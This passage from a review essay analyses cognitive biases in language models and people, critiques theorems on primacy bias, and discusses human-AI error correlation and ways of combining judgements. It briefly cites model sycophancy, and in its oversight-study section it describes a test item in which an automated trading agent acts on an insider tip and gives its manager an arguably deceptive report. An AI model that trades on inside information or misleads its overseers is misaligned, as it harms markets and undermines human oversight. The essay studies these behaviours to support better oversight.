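The main theorem is that any such model has some input whose parts can be reordered to change the probability of some output. Wu and colleagues conclude that primacy bias (giving too much weight to whatever comes first) is unavoidable.

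The theorem doesn't support that conclusion. Its third assumption already states that position affects the output, so the result follows almost from that alone. The theorem also doesn't give the direction of the effect, and it would hold equally well for a model that always favoured the last item. Also, not every effect of order is a bias, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" should lead to different answers.

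The step that is supposed to favour early words relies on a claim by Wu and colleagues that the total attention a position receives always falls from the start of a text to its end. Their proof leaves out a term and is valid only if later words give equal attention to the positions being compared. In a text of three words, suppose the second word gives 10% of its attention to the first and 90% to itself, and the third gives 5% to the first, 90% to the second and 5% to itself. The first word, which can attend only to itself, receives 1 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 1.15, and the second receives 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80. This example satisfies the first two assumptions but contradicts the claim.

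According to a second theorem, an earlier number always leaves some trace in the answer. But anchoring requires the answer to move toward the number, and the trace could instead push it away. The third theorem concerns how many runs it takes to remove order effects. Averaging over every possible order would remove them exactly, but would take 3,628,800 runs for ten items. Averaging over 100 random orders would typically leave an error of at most five percentage points. Sorting the items alphabetically first would also make the user's order irrelevant, in a single run, although it might favour whichever item came first.

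### Whether the theorem covers people

Wu and colleagues also tested predictions about people. In their first experiment, 289 people estimated quantities such as the length of the Mississippi, and saw a misleading number (the anchor) either before or after some background information. The anchor had more influence when it came first. Estimates were 51% as far from the anchor as the true value was when it came first, compared with 68% when it came later.

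The theory predicted an effect of 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations, and the paper reports 0.52. However, the averages and standard deviations in the paper imply an effect of about 0.79, which is outside that range. The prediction also depends little on the theory. With the value fitted to language models, the theoretical part of the formula comes to about 0.05, and a constant based on earlier studies of anchoring in people has to multiply this by 7 to 11 to reach the predicted range.

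In the second experiment, 175 people made estimates while remembering a number with two or six digits. The longer number increased the advantage of early anchors, and the advantage was smaller in people with better working memory. This supports the older idea, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call resource rationality, that many biases are sensible ways to use limited mental resources. But the theorem relies on causal masking and doesn't include limited memory. People have no such mask, since they can reread the background after seeing the number. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that human memory holds only about four items at once, and that people remember early items partly because they rehearse them.

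The experiments show a resemblance between people and models that the theorem doesn't explain. Causal masking also can't explain biases that have disappeared, because the newer models Wu and colleagues describe read text in the same order as the older ones.

### A good guess in the wrong place

A biased answer can also come from a reasonable guess that turns out to be wrong. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports tests in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decoded ciphers that shift every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The models tended to replace unusual words with more likely ones. The correct decoding of one message was "That's our way of thanking and what we base our work on," where "thinking" would be a more common word than "thanking."

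Bayes' rule shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose "thinking" is 50 times as likely as "thanking" in that sentence. For a model that knows the cipher well, the coded letters might be 1,000 times as likely if the word is "thanking" as if it is "thinking", so the odds are 20 to 1 in favour of "thanking", the right answer. A model that has barely learned the cipher might treat the letters as only 10 times as likely, which makes the odds 5 to 1 in favour of "thinking". We would therefore expect more such errors on unfamiliar ciphers, and the models' answers were indeed further from the correct one on rarer ciphers.

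Word frequency doesn't explain every error, though. In another message, GPT-4 wrote "decryption" instead of "decision", although "decision" was much more likely in that sentence. The word seems to have come from the instructions, which were about ciphers.

People, like models, sometimes give the answer that usually fits. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's ark, and early or smaller models often did the same. People who ask about animals on the ark almost always mean Noah's, so "two" is usually the answer they want. Similarly, after seeing a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", people often confidently remember seeing "sleep", even though it was not on the list. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to models that state something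 false because it fits the subject.

On this account, people and models should err in the same direction only when their experience is similar. That would explain why they err differently on altered riddles. Everyday questions rarely contain tricks, so people miss them, while a model that has read many riddles sees tricks that aren't there. The explanation is weak because researchers can make almost any error look like a good bet afterwards. To test it, they need to know what the system has seen, as they do when they compare common ciphers with rare ones.

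### When thinking makes things worse

If people and models fail for different reasons, more thinking should not always affect them the same way. Ryan Liu and colleagues tested this in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025), using six kinds of task on which deliberation is known to make people worse. Written reasoning also made models worse on three of them, including recognising faces and learning the rules of an artificial grammar from examples, but it generally didn't on the other three. One of those was choosing between options with many features, which strains human memory more than a model's because the model can refer back to the full list.

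Two later papers also found that reasoning can make models' answers worse, though neither compared models with people. In *BrainBench*, extended reasoning improved answers to questions about what someone meant socially, but worsened answers to some questions about everyday physics, where the first answer had been right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with more failures on problems about what other people believe. The longer reasoning was probably part of the cause, because limiting its length reduced the failures, though harder problems may also lead to longer reasoning.

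### What measurements inside models add

All this evidence comes from answers, but Huang and colleagues also recorded the internal activity of two models as they read pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair recommended a mental shortcut, such as relying on similar past cases, and the other warned against it. A simple classifier used this activity to identify which prompt the model had read, with an average accuracy of 97.8%.

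This is weaker evidence of a bias inside the model than it sounds, because the classifier only had to tell two instructions apart, not predict whether the answer would be biased.

Huang and colleagues then altered the activity to push the models away from the shortcut, which reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. But pushing in a random direction worked almost as well, differing by only 1.6%. An adjustment designed for one group of biases also worked about equally well on another. In one model, the setting that reduced judgement biases also lowered scores on other tests by 19 points. The measurements therefore don't identify a separate mechanism for each bias or show where the bias came from.

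Internal measurements may be more useful for sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study that traced it to the last stages of a model's processing, where agreement with the user overrode facts the model had learned. If so, a sycophantic answer isn't simply the model's best guess from limited knowledge.

### Which biases should fade

| Main cause | What should reduce the bias |
|---|---|
| Human writing | Different text, or later training on problems with checkable answers |
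| Approval | Different raters or scoring rules; more of the same training could make it worse |
| Reading in sequence | A different architecture, or averaging over several orders |
| A good guess from limited experience | More practice on unusual cases |

If a bias comes from copying or from good guesses, it should fade as training improves. The tempting wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle and belief bias in simple syllogisms fit this prediction, since both have nearly disappeared in the best models. If a bias comes from training for approval, it should fade only if developers change what they reward. A bias caused by causal masking would remain however much training improved.

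Anchoring is the best remaining candidate for a bias that models learn from human writing, since all seven of the newer models that Kraishan tested showed it in the same direction as people. But a tendency to copy from the prompt could also produce anchoring. To separate these explanations, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one on text that includes anchored judgements and one on text without them. If both models were equally anchored, human writing would be an unlikely cause.

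## When two judges do better than one

People who consult an assistant can choose how to combine its judgement with their own, even though they can't retrain it or easily remove their own biases. Whether combining the two helps depends on how large each judge's errors are and how much those errors overlap.

### What averaging removes

Suppose a buyer and an assistant each estimate the value of many houses after seeing inflated asking prices. The asking prices raise both sets of estimates by $6,000 on average. Each judge also misjudges particular houses, so each judge's errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of $8,000.

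Call the shared bias *b*, the variance of each judge's scatter σ², and the correlation between the two scatters ρ. One estimate is off by *b* + *e*₁ and the other by *b* + *e*₂, so their average is off by *b* + (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/2. The variance of (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/2 is (σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²)/4, which gives

mean squared error of the average = *b*² + σ²(1 + ρ)/2

A single judge's expected squared error is *b*² + σ². The table uses thousands of dollars, and the typical error is the square root of the total.

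| | Squared bias | Noise variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 36 | 64 | $10,000 |
| Average of two, ρ = 0 | 36 | 32 | $8,200 |
| Average of two, ρ = 0.5 | 36 | 48 | $9,200 |
| Average of two, ρ = 1 | 36 | 64 | $10,000 |

Averaging two judges' estimates halves the noise variance if their random errors are unrelated, but it doesn't reduce the bias they share. Even the average of a thousand independent judges with this bias would be about $6,000 too high. If the assistant instead underestimated by $6,000 on average, the two biases would cancel, and with unrelated random errors the typical error would fall to $5,700.

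A correlation between two judges' numerical errors can't detect a constant bias they share. It measures whether their errors rise and fall together, so it can be zero even if both judges overestimate house prices by $6,000 on average. When answers are either right or wrong, a bias that makes both judges miss the same questions does raise the correlation.

### When a less accurate partner helps

Now suppose neither judge is biased, but one is more accurate. Call the smaller error spread *s*₁ and the larger one *s*₂, and give the weaker judge a weight *w* between 0 and 1. The variance of the combined estimate is

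(1 − *w*)²*s*₁² + *w*²*s*₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρ*s*₁*s*₂

As *w* rises from zero, this variance initially changes at a rate of 2*s*₁(ρ*s*₂ − *s*₁), which is negative only if ρ is below *s*₁/*s*₂. So the weaker judge should get positive weight only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller spread to the larger. The best value of *w* is (*s*₁² − ρ*s*₁*s*₂)/(*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2ρ*s*₁*s*₂).

For example, if a model's errors have a spread of 6 and a person's have a spread of 10, the limit is 0.6.

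| Correlation | Best weight for the person | Error with best weight | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| 0.3 | 18% | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 6.0 | 7.2 |

At a correlation of 0.3, giving the person's estimate some weight can still bring the error below the model's 6, but a plain average would increase it. Above 0.6, the best weight for the person's estimate is negative, which means moving the combined estimate away from the person's. That is risky unless someone knows the correlation and both spreads precisely. Most people who consult an assistant know none of them.

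### How often people and models err together

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave 3,957 questions to people and to two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Many of the questions came up in overseeing AI systems, such as whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. The human answer to each question was the most common answer among three people, and it was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of the two models.

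For right-or-wrong answers, the chance that two judges with accuracies *p* and *q* are both wrong is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) + ρ√[*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)]

With these figures, the probability that both judges are wrong is 0.130 + 0.094, or about 22.5%. At least one of the two should therefore be right 77.5% of the time, close to the 78.0% that Shi and colleagues report. If the two judges' errors were independent, at least one would be right 87% of the time. The correlation between the errors therefore lowers the accuracy that a perfect combination could achieve by about nine points.

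Two other studies measured such correlations. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) had 136 people and four models judge whether photographs of things like damaged parcels and spoiled food were real or AI-generated. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared people's and GPT-5 models' forecasts of future events and of the results of 43 social science experiments.

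| Study | Task | Person and model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Overseeing AI, checking facts | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Tan and colleagues | Detecting generated photographs | 0.26 to 0.34 | 0.66 to 0.84 |
| Byun and Wilder | Forecasting events | 0.96 | Not reported |
| Byun and Wilder | Predicting experiments | 0.22 | Not reported |

In both studies that made the comparison, a model's errors were more like another model's than like people's. On seven of the eight question sets Shi and colleagues used, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was more accurate overall.

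Part of this difference may come from noise in the human answers. Tan and colleagues had fewer than three human judgements per image on average, and random variation in those judgements lowers any correlation.

Models' errors overlap partly because some questions are hard, not only because the models judge in similar ways. All four of Tan and colleagues' models missed the same 38.8% of generated images, compared with the 9.9% expected if their errors had been independent. But images from some generators were far harder to detect than others. Based on the published detection rates, all four models would still have missed about 29% of the images if their errors had been independent within each generator. Differences between generators therefore explain about two-thirds of the gap between 9.9% and 38.8%.

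The correlation of 0.96 for forecasts is even weaker evidence of shared bias. Two people who know nothing and answer roughly 50% to every yes-or-no question will both be about 50 points too low when the answer is yes and 50 points too high when it is no. If Byun and Wilder measured errors as the gap between forecast and outcome, as they appear to have done, unpredictable outcomes alone would produce a high correlation. Something about the questions or the scoring was also unusual, because people's average squared error was 0.514, about twice the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%.

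### Why a low correlation isn't enough

The chance that at least one of two judges is right is only a ceiling on their joint accuracy, and it can be high even when one judge answers at random. A coin flip shares no biases with Sonnet, so on yes-or-no questions it would be right half the time when Sonnet was wrong. At least one of the two would then be right about 83% of the time, compared with 78% for people and Sonnet. But the coin would be useless as an adviser because nobody could tell when to follow it.

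*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) also found that people may add little to a model's answers even when their errors are fairly independent of the model's. People answered 50% of the questions correctly and GPT-5-mini answered 69%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, compared with 12.7% in Shi and colleagues' study. These figures imply an error correlation of roughly 0.3, lower than the 0.41 that Shi and colleagues measured, but the people had less to add because they were less accurate.

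Both groups of researchers also chose questions that models often got wrong. Shi and colleagues rejected one test for hidden flaws in computer code because a model already scored 96% on it. When a model does that well, people have few errors to correct.

### Using advice of unknown quality

Choosing the best weight in the earlier example requires knowing how good each judge is. Someone trying a new model, or an old model on a new kind of question, lacks that information. Byun and Wilder asked what this person would have to assume to be sure of improving on their own forecast.

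The combined forecast is the person's forecast plus a fraction of the surprise in the model's forecast, meaning the part that the person's forecast couldn't have predicted. If the person knew exactly how the model's forecasts related to the truth, they could benefit from any informative surprise. Without that knowledge, they might adjust too far or in the wrong direction.

An improvement is guaranteed if the model's forecasts are related to the truth by at least some minimum amount and its errors have a zero or negative correlation with the person's. If the errors are positively correlated, the person needs

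γ < δ × *n*

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two errors with the outcome held fixed, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the model's forecast and the truth, and *n* is the share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is noise.

Suppose outcomes and model forecasts are each scaled to have a variance of 1, and δ is 0.5. If a quarter of the variance in a person's forecasts is noise, γ must be below 0.125, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.33. If 60% is noise, the limit on the correlation rises to about 0.71. A good forecaster therefore needs a more independent adviser than a poor one does.

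This condition is stricter than those in the earlier examples because it must hold for every plausible quality of the model. If it fails, the person may still gain from using the model but can't be sure of it. Even if it holds, it guarantees only an improvement over the person alone, which is offsetting rather than complementarity.

Byun and Wilder's data on social science experiments show that a second judge may add little compared with correcting a bias directly. Rescaling people's forecasts to fit the known results as well as possible cut their average squared error from 0.0104 to 0.0052. Combining the rescaled forecasts with the model's reduced the error only to 0.0051. This kind of rescaling requires past results, but where those exist, they may be more useful than another opinion.

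### What happened on average in experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (both figures are adjusted for small samples). How the combination compared with the better of the two varied by task and by whether the person or the AI was better alone.

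| | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks rested on only 34 comparisons and could be zero, but it differed reliably from the loss for decisions.

Two tasks from one experiment illustrate the last two rows. People classified birds correctly 81% of the time, an AI system 73%, and people using the system 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were correct 55% of the time, the AI system 73%, and people using the system 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it.

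This pattern could also arise because people made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. When the person is the better judge, the combination outperforms both if the person takes some of the AI system's good advice and ignores most of the bad. When the AI system is better, the person has to accept nearly all its correct answers just to match it. The comparison is also slightly biased against combinations, because it measures them against the higher of two scores, which tends to be partly due to luck.

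Their later review, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI and uses AI agents to find and read the papers. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the minority of comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The uncertainty ranges for this loss and the 2024 figure overlap substantially, so it isn't clear that combinations have become worse. The agents could have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

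People and a language model can do better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), both worked from the recommendations of a conventional planning program. People who also saw the model's decisions scored about 10% higher than the better of the two working separately.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and that they also improved on questions the AI couldn't solve by itself. The ceiling calculated earlier doesn't apply in such cases, because it assumes that someone must choose between two finished answers. In a conversation, a person can supply a missing fact or notice a faulty step, and the person and the AI can reach an answer neither had at the start.

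### Why most of the possible gain goes unused

In Shi and colleagues' data, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, while Sonnet was right and people wrong on 15.5%. Always choosing Sonnet therefore gives the correct answer on 55% of the questions where only one was right. Compared with that, someone who chose correctly on 60% of these questions would gain only 1.4 percentage points in overall accuracy, and someone who did so on 70% would gain 4.2 points. Gaining the full 12.7 points would require choosing correctly every time.

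The available signals aren't good enough for that. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen incorrect one 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Agreement among the three people was higher for the correct answer 64% of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) held AI accuracy at 66% and varied how well the system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. With better separation, people using the system were more likely to outperform both the system alone and their own unaided judgment. This may explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that showing confidence made no difference on average, since people have no reason to choose differently when the number is uninformative.

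Seeing a model's answer also makes people's errors more like the model's. Some of Shi and colleagues' participants saw Sonnet's three most likely answers, in random order and with a short reason for each. Their overall accuracy was 61.7%, almost the same as the 62.5% without help. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong, accuracy was 20.6% with help and 36.7% without. These figures imply that the error correlation between people and Sonnet rose from about 0.39 to 0.62. With help, people's errors were about as similar to Sonnet's as Gemini's were, and the ceiling on accuracy from combining people's answers with Sonnet's fell from 78% to about 72%.

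In one question, an automated trader bought shares after an insider tip and told its manager that it had considered the tip. The answer key counted this as honest because the message disclosed the tip. All three people working alone agreed, but all three who saw the suggestions called it deceptive. Two of those three were only moderately confident, and the third was less confident. Their options included the correct answer and a reason for it, so offering alternatives wasn't enough to prevent the mistake.

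Different people worked with and without help, and Shi and colleagues couldn't confirm that they were assigned at random. However, people with another form of help, based on Gemini, showed the same pattern. On questions that Gemini got wrong, their accuracy was 21.8%, compared with 36.2% for people working alone.

Most experiments may also end before people learn when to trust the system. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers underestimate what people and AI can achieve together because they neglect this learning. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues described earlier, feedback helped people reject a consistently wrong assistant. It is harder to learn when to reject an assistant that is usually right, because its mistakes are rare and may have little in common.

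### Judging separately

People who write down their own answer before seeing the model's, as suggested earlier for doctors, form an independent judgement, but they can still abandon it afterwards. Combining the two answers by a fixed rule, like the one for pooled diagnoses, prevents that. If a person must make the final decision, the model could supply evidence without a conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking experiment in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict.

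Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested a rule for yes-or-no decisions. A person and a machine judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. When people are right with probability *p*, the machine is right with probability *m*, and all errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*m*

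The tree is right if both people would be right, or if they would disagree and the machine is right. With *p* at 70%, a majority of three people is right 78.4% of the time, and the tree gives these results:

| Machine alone | Tree |
|---|---|
| 65% | 76.3% |
| 75% | 80.5% |
| 85% | 84.7% |
| 95% | 88.9% |

The tree overrules the machine only when two people disagree with the machine, so the tree is more accurate than the machine only if two people who agree are more reliable than the machine. If each person is right 70% of the time (*p* = 0.7) and they judge independently, two people who agree are right 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) of the time, or 84.5%. That figure is lower if their errors are correlated, because they are then more likely to agree on a wrong answer.

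Berger and colleagues applied the rule to existing judgements about skin cancer, deepfake videos, future events and whether offenders would be rearrested. In all six datasets, the rule was more accurate than a majority of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the machine alone in all six, so when two people opposed the machine, they must have been wrong more often than right.

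The tree is therefore a good way to improve on a group of people where the law or public trust requires a person to approve each decision. Where only accuracy matters, the machine alone would have done better. The researchers combined the judgements after they were made, and a second person who knew that a colleague and the machine disagreed might have judged the case differently.

### Sending each question to the stronger judge

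Another arrangement gives each question to whichever judge is more likely to get it right. Xu and colleagues did this using the confidence of people and GPT-5-mini, adjusted to match their past accuracy. This method answered 69.3% of questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and judges. Even when they picked the best rule for assigning questions in each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better judge. Some rules helped a little. The best ones for Sonnet and unassisted people gained about one point over Sonnet alone, out of a possible 12 on those questions.

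Passing questions to people only when a model is unsure doesn't catch the mistakes it makes confidently. On unsafe tasks for household robots, Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts, so a rule based on its consistency never passed those questions to people, who would have got them right.

Sometimes the answer itself is a better guide. In 800 judgements, none of Tan and colleagues' four models called a real photograph fake. In a similar setting, one could accept a model's verdict of "fake" and send only the remaining images to a person. This would catch some fakes that people miss, but it wouldn't stop people from wrongly rejecting real photographs, as they did with 36% of them.

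Different judges can also take different parts of a task. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 review, combinations that divided the work tended to do better, though other features of those experiments could explain the difference. The benefit probably depends on whether a task can be broken up. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split difficult questions and pass the uncertain parts to people, human accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but didn't change on detecting deception. Their explanation is that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI was being deceptive.

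### Asking the model for the other side

People can also ask a model to argue against the obvious answer. Byun and Wilder tested several prompts of this kind, including instructions to correct likely human errors, reason differently from people, and take a contrarian view. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task produced a negative error correlation.

The contrarian prompt for predicting the results of social science experiments changed the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34. It made the model's own forecasts less accurate, raising their squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but combining them with the rescaled human forecasts reduced squared error by about 6%, compared with 3% for the ordinary prompt. On forecasts of events, the same prompt halved the correlation but left it positive, and the combination hardly improved.

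Prompts rarely worked, probably in part because they change how a model reasons without giving it new information. To err in the opposite direction from people, a model would have to know which way people were wrong. When Byun and Wilder told the model to predict and correct human errors about future events, the correlation rose to 0.995.

These tests used a formula to combine the forecasts, so they don't show how people would respond to contrarian advice. Such advice may be risky, because models in the conspiracy experiments argued persuasively for false claims when told to. Asking a model for the strongest objection to one's own view is probably safest when the objection rests on checkable facts.
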